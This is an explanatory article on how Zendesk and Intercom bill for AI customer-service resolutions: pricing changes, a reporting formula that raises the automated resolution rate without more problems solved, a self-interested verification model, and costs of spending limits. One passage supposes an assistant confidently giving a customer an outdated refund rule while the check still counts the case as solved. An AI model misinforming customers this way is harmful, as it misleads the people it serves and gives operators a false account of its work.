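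Zendesk's earlier pricing already made handoffs to a human free, because it counted only problems solved without a live agent. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) also says that customers will "continue to be billed only for Verified resolutions". PYMNTS, however, presents free handoffs as a change, writing that Zendesk "no longer charges" for conversations that a human finishes.

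The automated resolution rate that managers see did change. It used to include only verified resolutions and now also includes contained ones. Suppose agents finish 2,000 of the example firm's conversations, and the model verifies 6,500 of the other 8,000. The reported rate rises from 65% to 80%, although the assistant has not solved any more problems. A firm with a target for this rate should keep using the verified figure, or it may relax its routing rules just because the formula changed.

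Zendesk says the check behind the verified figure is independent, according to TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software*, but Zendesk uses its own model for the check and earns money when a conversation passes. The model also has access only to the conversation, so it could count a problem as solved when the customer was confidently given an outdated refund rule.

Prices may still rise. Zendesk says existing customers' charges will not increase during the transition, and it will give them 30 days' notice before moving them to the new prices. The move will typically happen when they renew, according to its *Documentation resources for understanding automated resolution usage*.

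Intercom's bills are also worth checking. According to Sher, if a customer asks for a person but stops replying when the assistant requests more details, Intercom counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it. Yet according to the same page, Intercom doesn't charge when a customer explicitly asks for a human. A firm that finds many charges for these abandoned requests may have a handoff form that makes customers give up.

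A spending limit can also cause an unintended pause. When a firm uses up its allowance of resolutions, Zendesk charges for extra ones by default, but the firm can choose to stop the assistant instead and send more requests to live agents. If the example firm chose to stop and reached its limit on a busy morning, it could have 340 customers waiting by the evening even though the assistant was working properly. The firm should set an alert well below the limit and pay for the extra resolutions until enough agents are ready.
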